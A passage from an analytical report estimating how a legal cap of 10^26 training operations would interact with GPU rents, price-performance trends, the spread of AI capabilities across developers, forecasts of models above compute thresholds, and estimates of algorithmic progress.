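Customers who rent chips also get only part of the benefit of newer ones. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that from 1 October the neocloud Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200 on demand. The B200 costs 1.9 times as much to rent and has a little over twice the 16-bit speed, so switching to it would cut the cost per operation by perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. By Epoch AI's figures, a buyer pays 43 per cent less for the same performance with a GB200, which is from the same generation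 as the B200, than with an H100. While newer chips are scarce, their owners can keep much of the improvement.

A new entrant that owns no chips should therefore look at rents first. At Nebius's price of $4.50, the capped run would cost $316 million, two-thirds more than at the transaction index. The entrant might not find enough chips at any advertised price. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. Most rental business is under contracts of at least six months, and providers had begun to demand better terms, such as larger upfront payments.

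Purchase prices matter more to a company that can buy its own chips and keep them busy. About 8,000 H100s would cost roughly $208 million at the 2025 price, and their owner could complete one capped run in a year and then start another. GB300s with the same total performance would cost about $89 million. Both figures exclude the servers, the building and the power. Cheaper hardware therefore helps established companies first, and new entrants benefit only when enough chips come onto the rental market.

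Rents for newer chips started to fall in November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese account of reporting by The Information, quotes an executive who said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. Another executive had just agreed leases on Blackwell chips for up to 20 per cent less than the October average. On-demand rents for the B200 fell by 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November. Nobody knows how long the decline will last. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that two investors turned down start-ups that trade computing capacity because they doubted the shortage was permanent.

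### The run after five and ten years

The table below projects the cost of a capped run by starting from the unrounded $192 million and dividing by (1 + annual improvement) once for each year. Costs are in 2026 dollars. The four improvement rates are Epoch AI's central estimate, the two ends of its interval and the slow rate it measured between 2023 and mid-2024.

| Annual gain in price-performance | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
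|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $182 million | $171 million | $144 million | $107 million |
| 36% | $141 million | $104 million | $41 million | $8.9 million |
| 49% | $129 million | $87 million | $26 million | $3.6 million |
| 66% | $116 million | $70 million | $15 million | $1.2 million |

In the first year, the run's cost differs by about $50 million between the 6 per cent and 49 per cent paths, roughly the size of the rise in one-year contract prices over the preceding winter. After ten years, the run costs thirty times as much on the 6 per cent path as on the 49 per cent path. Its cost would fall below $10 million after about seven and a half years at 49 per cent a year, and after about fifty years at 6 per cent. Whether only a few rich developers could still afford the run in the 2030s under a fixed cap depends heavily on which path is closer to the truth.

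The faster path fits the long-term evidence better. The slow rate lasted only about a year and a half, while most buyers were still choosing the same generation of chips, and a near-doubling followed. The nine-year comparison with the P100 and the longer study of Nvidia's chips both give rates above 40 per cent. For the rate to stay at 6 per cent for a decade, several new generations of chips would have to offer hardly any more computing for the money. That could happen if progress in chipmaking slowed sharply or if Nvidia and its suppliers kept most of the gains as profit, but the longer comparisons contain nothing comparable.

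All four paths assume that rents follow purchase price-performance, but in 2026 they did not. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same hourly rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, so their cost per operation had fallen only through inflation. A long shortage would delay the fall in costs and affect new entrants most. High rents also give investors a strong reason to build more data centres, and if they can get the chips and power, the extra supply should eventually bring rents closer to the cost of owning the hardware. The 49 per cent path is therefore more useful as a guide to 2031 than to 2027.

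The projections also understate the later cost of the whole project. If staff and data add $50 million to the October 2026 cost and never get cheaper, the total on the 49 per cent path would fall from $242 million to about $54 million in ten years, rather than to $3.6 million. Only a developer that could hire fewer people or reuse someone else's data and methods would get close to $3.6 million.

### How a cap could itself change prices

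A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would also affect the price of legal runs. Developers who had planned larger runs would need fewer chips for training, and less competition for chips would tend to lower rents. If H100 rents fell by 30 per cent, the price of a run at the cap would drop immediately from $192 million to $135 million. More developers could then afford a run at the cap, but illegal runs would become cheaper too.

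The decline in November 2026 is the closest available evidence of what softer demand can do. NOWnews describes a trading event for chip contracts where 59 per cent of participants wanted to sell, only 23 per cent wanted to buy, and some AI companies were trying to pass on capacity they had already agreed to rent. But the evidence is weak, because providers were also clearing stock and public quotes cover only a small part of the market, which runs mainly on private contracts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also still thought the world had built far too little computing capacity.

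A large customer can put many chips on the market by not renewing a contract. IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026), a Chinese report on research by SemiAnalysis, describes doubts about whether Anthropic would renew a contract with SpaceX for about 50,000 H200s. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said Anthropic was very likely to keep renting. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so at 40 per cent utilisation the cluster could complete a capped run in about two months. SpaceX had also cut its quotes for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12, and was offering some capacity for delivery in early 2027 at about $5.

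A cap might have a much smaller effect, because most accounts of the 2026 shortage emphasise the use of finished models rather than training. Companies could move chips from a cancelled training run to answering customers' requests, or use them for several runs of the permitted size. SemiAnalysis argued in the spring that AI tools could return five to ten times what they cost, so customers would tolerate much higher prices before cutting back. If so, other users would quickly take up the chips a cap freed. But a cap would also slow the improvement of new models, which could eventually weaken customers' demand for using them.

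Over several years, a cap could push prices the other way. Chipmakers spend heavily on developing new chips because they expect large sales, including to the largest training projects. If those projects disappeared, Nvidia and its rivals might release new generations less often or invest less in each one. Cloud companies might also build fewer data centres, just as some operators dropped projects in early 2026 when more expensive servers reduced their expected profits. The slowdown would be limited as long as the same chips also ran models for users, since chipmakers would still profit from making that work cheaper.

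No one appears to have measured either effect, but an example shows how they could combine. Suppose the cap lowers rents by 20 per cent immediately and slows the improvement in price-performance from 49 to 36 per cent a year. A capped run would cost less than it would without the law for about two and a half years, and more after that. After five years it would cost $33 million, compared with $26 million without the law, and after ten years $7 million, compared with $3.6 million. All four figures are a small fraction of the run's cost in October 2026. To keep the cost above $100 million for a decade, the cap would have to hold the annual improvement below 7 per cent, even if it did not lower rents at the start.

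## Counting who can reach the cap

A fixed cap stops the leading developers from enlarging their training runs, while falling computing costs let others catch up. To judge how much difference the cap makes, it helps to know how AI capabilities spread without one.

### How capabilities spread without a cap

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of this process. A developer's money buys a number of operations, which depends on the price-performance of chips. Those operations then produce a level of performance, which depends on the efficiency of the training methods. One line of arithmetic captures the idea:

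- Effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute means operations adjusted for better methods. If methods become three times as efficient, 10^25 operations count as 3 × 10^25.

Better chips or methods have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93 per cent accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, for the richest developer as well as the poorest.

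Pilz and colleagues then follow three groups. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies adding AI tools to their products, have substantial budgets but don't try to lead. Individuals, academics and small projects can afford very little computing. When a new capability requires a certain level of model performance, the large investors reach it first, the secondary actors can reproduce it later, and eventually individuals can too. By then the large investors have used the same improvements to reach newer capabilities.

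The developers with the largest budgets stay ahead because better chips and methods multiply everyone's effective compute by the same factor. A developer that spends 100 times as much as a rival has 100 times the effective compute this year and every year after. This assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new chips and methods, and that actors use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, large developers have raised their spending faster than others and kept some of their methods private, which widens the gap. They also sell access to their models and sometimes publish the parameters, which can spread a capability long before anyone else could afford to reproduce it.

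### What a cap does to the leaders' head start

Pilz and colleagues do not consider a legal cap, so applying one to their model is an inference. A cap of 10^26 limits the number of operations that money can buy for a single run:

- Effective compute under the cap = algorithmic efficiency × (spending × operations per dollar, up to 10^26)

If a leader has $1.9 billion to spend on a training run and a follower has $19 million, their budgets buy about 10^27 and 10^25 operations at October 2026 prices. The table shows how far ahead the leader is in operations and how long the follower needs to match the leader's newest model. It assumes that both budgets stay the same, that price-performance rises by 49 per cent a year, and that methods become three times as efficient each year, which is the estimate MIRI cites.

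| Years since the cap began | Leader's advantage, no cap | Leader's advantage, with cap | Follower's delay, no cap | Follower's delay, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times | 10 times | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 100 times | 3 times | 3.1 years | 9 months |
| 5.8 | 100 times | None | 3.1 years | None |

The leader loses most of its advantage on the first day, when it has to cut its run by nine-tenths. Cheaper chips remove the rest within six years. Better methods continue to improve both developers' models, but they no longer help the leader stay ahead unless it has methods the follower lacks.

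Pilz and colleagues describe a similar effect at performance ceilings. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on them has brought little benefit since. Leaders at such a ceiling gain almost nothing from further efficiency, while smaller actors continue to approach it, so the leaders slowly lose their advantage. They also have little reason to push past it, because a better model would hardly be more useful. A developer stopped by a legal ceiling at 10^26 operations, however, would know that a larger run could be very valuable.

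A smaller lead also means less warning. Heim and Pilz's research summary, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, uses the term "critical period" for the time between a leader's discovery of a capability and its spread to many others. During that time, a government can learn about the danger from a few large companies it already knows. The companies can also use their better models for defence, for example by finding flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them.

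If a dangerous capability needs 10^27 operations with today's methods, then without a cap the leader in the example could produce it immediately and the follower could do so 3.1 years later. Under the cap, the leader would have to wait about 2.1 years for methods to improve tenfold. The follower would still get there after 3.1 years, because its runs would not have reached the cap by then. The cap would delay the capability's first appearance by about two years, but it would also cut the warning time between the leader and the follower from about three years to one. For a capability that needs 10^28 operations today, the warning time would shrink to about five months.

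That may still be worthwhile. Nobody would have the capability during those two years, and governments could prepare for it. But they would be preparing for something no one had observed, and the prohibition would leave them without a model to test. Once several developers have reached the cap, the first to find a dangerous capability could also be a newcomer without a team to test for it. Pilz and colleagues warn that even leading developers may miss such capabilities until the public is using the model.

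The follower's projected arrival date holds only if algorithms improve as quickly under the cap as they did before it. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gives arguments both ways. Researchers who could no longer rely on larger runs might work harder on algorithms. But larger runs may be part of the reason algorithms have improved so quickly, in which case a cap would slow followers as well as leaders.

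### What the leaders would keep

Better methods would probably be the most durable advantage. If a developer's private techniques let it train an equally capable model with a third of the operations its rivals need, it would be about a year ahead of them at the same cap, based on MIRI's estimate of progress. Good data and experienced engineers would help in the same way. These advantages last only while they stay private, and staff can move to a competitor or publish what they know.

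The largest developers would also have far more chips than a single capped run needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers covered, 615,000. At 40 per cent utilisation, OpenAI's chips could in principle perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours, and SpaceXAI's in under five days. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If it used half its chips only for capped runs, it could complete more than 100 in a year.

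A leader could use that capacity to try many designs and keep the best model, or to train a separate model for each field. It could also run more copies of the finished model than a newcomer could, which Pilz and colleagues expect to help with defence even when the leader's model is no better than anyone else's. But none of these uses restores the time governments would once have had between the first model with a dangerous capability and the second.

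Owners of models trained before the law would have a temporary lead if the law let them keep using those models. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. With methods improving threefold a year, a run of 10^26 operations would match Grok 4 after about a year and a half.

Closed models already have only a short lead over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in at least one area that matters for safety. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Anyone who downloads such a model gets its capabilities without paying for a training run, and a count of organisations that can afford 10^26 operations leaves these users out.

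### Forecasts and actual counts

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of how many organisations could reach a cap. The closest evidence is forecasts of how many models will be trained with more than a given number of operations if there is no cap.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the largest training run of each year from spending, computing per dollar and run length. It then distributes the other models below that run in the pattern observed since 2010, with a few near the top and many far below. Finally, it estimates how many notable models developers will release each year and counts those above each threshold. Notable models are those that set records, attract many citations or users, or matter in some other way.

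The median projection was about 10 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure fell to 61 in a scenario where AI progress disappoints and spending grows little further, and rose to 528 in one where many developers share in a spending boom.

A second forecast from 2025 used the same database. Based on scenarios for how training compute would be distributed across new releases, it projected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The two forecasts broadly agree, but their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they had used separate data.

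The best documented count stops in mid-2025. By then, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, from 12 developers, and another 22 that might have passed that level. The total would have to grow three- to ninefold in three and a half years to reach the range in the second forecast. Only two models on the list were above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, whose figure Epoch AI calls speculative. Adding Grok 4 makes three, compared with a projection of about 10 by the start of 2026.

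This shortfall is weak evidence that the projection was wrong, because developers have become less willing to disclose how they train their models. When they disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. All five developers in its study of chip use had enough hardware at the end of 2025 for many runs of 10^26 operations, so the true count is probably higher than three.

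The overall number of notable models gives mixed evidence for Epoch AI's projections. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Those 85 models alone nearly match the 88 that Epoch AI's researchers had extrapolated for the whole world. But the report also found that releases fell from the previous year in every major region, while both of Epoch AI's higher scenarios assume continued exponential growth.

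An official count could settle some of this for the lower threshold. *Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish an up-to-date list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the category that the 10^25 threshold helps to define. The Commission does not appear to have published one by December 2026.

Even an accurate forecast of this kind would not show how many developers would reach a cap of 10^26. Epoch AI's projection estimates the size of other models as fractions of the largest run, which grows about 4.6-fold each year, but a cap would fix the size of that run. Developers of models projected to exceed 10^26 would have to shrink them, abandon them or break the law, and some might replace one large run with several legal ones. Epoch AI's researchers say they did not account for the effect of regulation itself.

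A cap would also change the sources of growth. In the median projection, spending on the largest run triples each year while hardware price-performance improves only 1.3-fold. A cap would remove much of the reason for leaders to spend more on a single run, so growth in the number of developers at the cap would depend more on cheaper chips and on the budgets of smaller organisations. Both forecasts also count models rather than developers. Twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and a cap would give rich developers even more reason to train several.

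Scharre earlier projected how quickly old frontier capabilities would become affordable, assuming that price-performance doubles every 2.1 years and algorithmic efficiency every 8.4 months. He estimated that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in 2022. On these assumptions, training an equally good model would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. The cost of any given capability would fall roughly a thousandfold over five years.

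In that projection, cheaper chips cut the cost about fivefold and better algorithms cut it about 140-fold. The number of organisations able to match an older model trained at the cap should therefore grow much faster than the number able to pay for a new run at the cap. Scharre's figure for 2026 looks somewhat low. At the October rental price, $250,000 buys about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/160 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If methods improved threefold a year for four years, matching GPT-4 would take about 1/81 as many operations as the original run and cost about $500,000.

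### From a falling price to a number of organisations

Suppose that 20 organisations can pay for a capped run today. The starting number is hypothetical, but a formula can show how it might grow:

- Organisations later = 20 × (today's price ÷ later price)^k

The exponent k describes how budgets are distributed. If k is 1, the number of organisations that can afford to reach the cap is inversely proportional to the price, so halving the price doubles the number. The higher k is, the more organisations have budgets just below the current price. If the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by 49 per cent a year, the price falls by a factor of 7.3 in five years, and with k at 1 the number of organisations rises from 20 to 147.

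| Distribution of budgets | Effect of halving the price | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter (k = 0.5) | 41% more organisations | 30 | 54 | 147 |
| Inverse proportion (k = 1) | Twice as many | 44 | 147 | about 1,080 |
| Steeper (k = 1.5) | 2.8 times as many | 66 | 398 | about 7,900 |

After five years, the steepest distribution gives seven times as many organisations able to reach the cap as the flattest. The rate at which price-performance improves matters about as much. With k at 1, the number of organisations after five years would be 27 if price-performance improved by 6 per cent a year, 93 at 36 per cent and 252 at 66 per cent.

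Epoch AI's counts offer a rough check on k. Twelve developers had passed 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and at most two were known to have passed 10^26. That sixfold drop for a tenfold increase in size implies a k of about 0.8, which would turn 20 organisations into 94 after five years. Counting models over a wider range gives a lower k of about 0.5, since Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations and 33 above 10^25. Both estimates use the sizes that developers chose, which may be well below what they could afford, and a few undisclosed models above 10^26 would change the first estimate considerably. The ten-year figures are even less reliable, because no one knows whether thousands of organisations would want to train a large model.

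The formula also leaves out possible budget growth, which would raise the count, and fixed costs, which would lower it. If every organisation's budget rose by 20 per cent a year, the 147 would become about 365. If the project carries the fixed $50 million for staff and data assumed earlier, its total cost falls from $242 million to about $76 million in five years, and the number able to pay rises from 20 to only 64.

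### Who would actually do it

Many large companies could pay $190 million today but are nowhere near ready to train a frontier model. Saudi Aramco, an oil company, is already on Epoch AI's list with a model of 1.1 × 10^25 operations, but most companies of its size are not. The 20 in the example therefore have to be organisations that already budget this much for computing. Counting everyone with enough money would give a much larger starting number and a less dramatic increase afterwards.

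It is less clear whether new organisations would want to train at the cap. Even as training gets cheaper, a bank that needs a good language model can still rent one or download an open one. A cap might make training less attractive, because a newcomer would pay to reproduce what several rivals already sell. But it could make training more attractive to a government that wants its own model or a company that distrusts foreign suppliers, because either could match the size of the largest legal run in the world and know that no competitor could legally exceed it.

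Finding skilled staff is likely to remain a barrier for longer than finding money. Pilz and colleagues describe large training runs as a sophisticated engineering challenge that requires talented researchers, so having the chips doesn't guarantee a powerful model. A fixed cap should make the work easier over time, because engineers would repeat a run of the same size each year with better software and more colleagues who had done it before. Without a cap, engineers would keep meeting new problems in the largest runs.

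Data should become less of an obstacle for the same reason, since a capped run doesn't need ever more text. Epoch AI's researchers thought that public data was unlikely to limit the growth of even the largest runs before 2030, partly because developers are learning to train on text written by AI. A newcomer might still lack the best private data, but that would affect the quality of its model more than its ability to complete the run.

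AI chips look scarce to buyers in 2026, but the total supply is far larger than a capped training run needs. According to Epoch AI, chipmakers could not get enough high-bandwidth memory in 2025, or enough of the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory. Even so, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equal to 2 million H100s, enough for about 250 capped runs a year. The difficulty for a newcomer is getting about 8,000 chips while the shortage lasts.

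Export controls keep some buyers from getting the best chips. Scharre projected that by 2027 a developer limited to older, permitted chips would pay about ten times as much for training, if American controls stayed the same and worked perfectly. That would raise the price of a training run at the cap from $190 million to $1.9 billion. Most small organisations could not afford that, but a large Chinese company or the Chinese state could.

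The cap would also make the controls less effective against a rich rival. Without a cap, an American developer with $1.9 billion could perform 10^27 operations, while a Chinese developer with the same budget, paying ten times as much per operation, could perform only 10^26. Under the cap, both would stop at 10^26, though the Chinese developer would have spent ten times as much.

Chip controls leak in practice. Epoch AI's analysis of trade data for 2024 and 2025 found a pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Even at $48,000 per H100, the top of Epoch AI's price range for a chip and its share of the server and network, $3 billion would buy 62,500 chips, which together could complete a capped run in about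 seven weeks. The trade data don't show who received the chips or whether any one buyer got that many.

These barriers can reduce the count sharply. To illustrate with invented fractions, if half of the 147 organisations could get the chips, half of those had the staff, and a third of the remainder wanted to train at the cap, only about 12 would do so. The barriers overlap, however, since an organisation rich enough to reserve chips can usually hire engineers too. An established developer could also remove several barriers for a customer at once by renting out its chips along with its training software and engineers.

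### Whether developers would cluster just below the cap

Some clustering just below the cap seems almost certain, because developers that would have trained with 10^27 operations would have to stop at 10^26, and competition would push them to use most of what the law allowed. Epoch AI's median projection places a great many models above 10^26 by 2030, so many of them could end up near the cap, though some developers would drop their plans if they couldn't make a larger model.

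Developers who can afford to reach the cap would probably stop slightly short of it, to leave room for counting errors and for later fine-tuning if the law adds it to the total. Many others would stay well below the cap because a smaller model costs less to train and run. A typical year has produced only about three notable models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Under a fixed cap, that number should rise as more organisations can afford the largest legal run.

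Clustering would make it harder to tell which developers could break the law. Before the cap, a developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations shows that it can perform a run that large. Under the cap, a company that can barely afford 9 × 10^25 operations and one that could afford 10^27 would produce models of the same size. A regulator that counted only finished models would miss the difference, so it would also have to estimate how much computing each developer could obtain. Estimates based on benchmark scores would not help much near the limit, because their average error, a factor of 2.2, is too large to distinguish a run of 9 × 10^25 operations from one of 1.5 × 10^26.

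## Tracking what a capped run can produce

A run of 10^26 operations yields a more capable model each year, because training methods and data keep improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5 but beats it on a range of benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions.

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a yearly factor, g, such as the threefold saving in operations that MIRI cites. Over several years the gains multiply:

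- Size of run that a capped run matches after t years = 10^26 × g^t

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a capped run in five years would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^28 operations using today's methods. The larger run would be nearly 50 times the size of Grok 4's, the largest known, and would cost about $47 billion at October 2026 rental prices. The capped run might by then cost $26 million.

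### What the estimates measure

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023, starting from a scaling law for a model's loss, L:

- L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that remains however large N and D become, and the other letters are constants. The researchers treated better methods as if they enlarged the model and the dataset, so the effective values of N and D grow exponentially over time. Training compute is roughly proportional to N multiplied by D, so the two growth rates combine into a single yearly rate at which the compute needed to reach a given error falls.

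This calculation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the researchers later conceded that they clearly don't, and that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. But other estimates are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, lists Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and a threefold estimate based on the falling price of using open models.

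Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured performance on tests instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability, C. They then related capability to training operations, F:

- C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from more computing, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each family's models with the same recipe at different sizes. The average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

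Three families are a small sample. The Llama 2 models alone imply fourfold progress and the Llama 3.1 models twentyfold, and the full range is 1 to 50. The researchers also found about ninefold progress when they tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models.

The same calculation suggests that if training compute stopped growing, models would improve at a little over half the recent pace. The best models have been gaining about 0.55 units of capability a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods and data alone would add about 0.3. GPT-5 scores 1.05 units above the original GPT-4, so capped models would take about three and a half years to improve that much, or two to ten years across the range of estimates.

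MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures, but for a different quantity, the rate at which the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has reached it. For each of several scores on a widely used index of benchmarks, the author found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached the score with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The median line gives a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gives a nearly 60-fold fall.

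A critic commenting on the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took the spread of its individual lines, from about twofold to 30,000-fold, as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, but withdrew that objection after the author removed them and the weighted average fell only to 44, while the median stayed at 16. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, and models that reason at length before answering move some of the computing from training to use. The author expected catch-up progress of 20-fold a year overall, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. Even the critic thought that threefold a year was too low.

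Followers can improve faster than leaders partly because they can train on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI points out that this kind of distillation helps a developer match an existing model cheaply but doesn't produce capabilities beyond those of the largest runs so far. Compounding the 16-fold figure for five years would therefore badly overstate how good the best capped model could become. The figure is more useful for estimating how soon a smaller run could match that model. At 16-fold progress a year, a developer could match it one year later with about 6 × 10^24 operations, which would cost $12 million at October 2026 rents. At threefold progress, the cost would be $64 million.

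| Estimate | Yearly factor | What it covers | Run that 10^26 operations would match after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | Loss after pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.4 × 10^28 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1 to 50) | Benchmark performance of the most capable models | 7.8 × 10^29 |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | A researcher's best guess for all training, including post-training | 10^31 |
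| MIRI | 16 to 60 | Catching up with capabilities that already exist | Does not apply |

The tenfold guess and the threefold estimate come from the same researcher, who has criticised the threefold estimate and thinks the evidence is too poor to defend any particular number. Still, the threefold figure excludes post-training and covers only the period before the reasoning models of 2024. A cap planner who assumes threefold progress is therefore more likely to underestimate the recent rate than to overestimate it.

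Under a cap, the rate at which capped runs improve should become easier to measure. Methods have improved for years while runs have grown, so researchers now have to separate the two effects. If many developers trained with just under 10^26 operations every year, any improvement in their models would have to come from methods, data or more computing at the time of use. A regulator that knew each model's operation count could follow the trend from test scores alone.

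Sudden changes would be harder to identify with confidence. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But their method also gave false alarms in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration, so a regulator could treat a detection as a reason to investigate but not as proof.

### Whether a cap would slow progress

All these estimates come from years in which the largest training runs grew about fivefold annually, so they aren't direct evidence of how quickly methods would improve if the runs stopped growing. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a strict enough limit should slow them down.

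In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, a co-author of MIRI's draft agreement, tried to find out how strict a cap would need to be. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. He chose these models because they were among the best open models when released and their developers had described the training in detail.

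For each innovation, Barnett estimated the operations used to train every model in the original paper and added them up. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. Training the models in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these were faster ways to do the same mathematics or to spread it across many chips, and researchers could check them without training a whole model.

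Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under various limits. Restricting researchers to either the operations used to train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, or the speed of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. These limits are far stricter than a cap on single runs, because they would apply to everything a researcher or company did in a given period, or to all the chips it owned. The most demanding innovation on the list, a method for training models to predict several words at once, took 3.85 × 10^23 operations in all, so a cap of 10^26 operations per run would not have blocked any of them.

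However, among innovations that needed more than negligible computing, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, Barnett projects a median of 10^24 operations by 2028. If the trend continued, the median would reach 10^26 around 2033, but even then that total would cover many separate experiments, each well below the cap.

The published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to confirm that a method still helps in a large model, so the research used more computing than they report. Barnett also had no data from companies that keep their methods secret. But researchers with less computing would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. More fundamentally, he counted innovations without weighting them by how much they helped. If the half that fit under the GPT-2 limit brought only small improvements,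 that limit would have slowed progress much more than the count suggests.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various innovations to measure how much computing each one saved. Most saved less than half, and together the innovations they tested cut the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. Nearly all the rest of the historical gain that they could reconstruct came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run.

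The larger of the two changes was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to runs of about 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023, suggests that the switch cut the computing needed by a factor of about 350. The other change was a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the two changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed progress from 2012 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

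If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from a few old ones that became more useful as developers enlarged their runs. They conclude that limits on computing, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. The estimate that capped models would keep improving at more than half the recent pace would then be too high, because it assumes that better methods save the same proportion of computing at every scale.

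A cap as high as 10^26 would remove only part of this effect. Developers could no longer get more from old methods by making the largest runs bigger, but a new design could still provide whatever benefit it has at 10^26 operations, which is thousands of times the scale of that extrapolation. Discovering such a design need not take a large run, since the transformer took 4 × 10^19 operations. Recognising its value may take more compute, because some methods look useless in small experiments, but tests of up to 10^26 operations would remain legal. Progress under the cap might therefore be less steady, with several slow years and then a jump.

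The evidence for scale-dependence is also limited. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used fewer than 10^18 operations, so applying the results to large models is a bold extrapolation. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested innovations on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two methods that they expected to help only at scale made training less efficient in the smaller model and left efficiency roughly unchanged in the larger one, which fits their theory. Three others together made training 3.5 times as efficient in the smaller model but only 1.8 times as efficient in the larger one, which is hard to reconcile with their classification of those methods as equally useful at any scale. They conclude that hardware restrictions may slow progress but cannot prevent all of it.

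Better data may matter more than either study accounts for. Epoch AI observes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone. Developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and AI-written material aimed at the tasks they care about, and they pay billions of dollars for data. A cap on operations would restrict these improvements in data only to the extent that it counted the computing used to write the data.

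AI systems could also take over more of the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI paper, warns that algorithmic work may be among the first intellectual work that AI automates, which could make progress faster than the current trend. According to the Epoch AI essay, a shortage of computing would probably hold back such a feedback loop. Its author still gives roughly a 15 per cent chance that, once AI research is automated, methods would improve 100,000-fold in a year. By the end of that year, a capped run would match a run of 10^31 operations using the old methods.

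### What can grow outside the capped run

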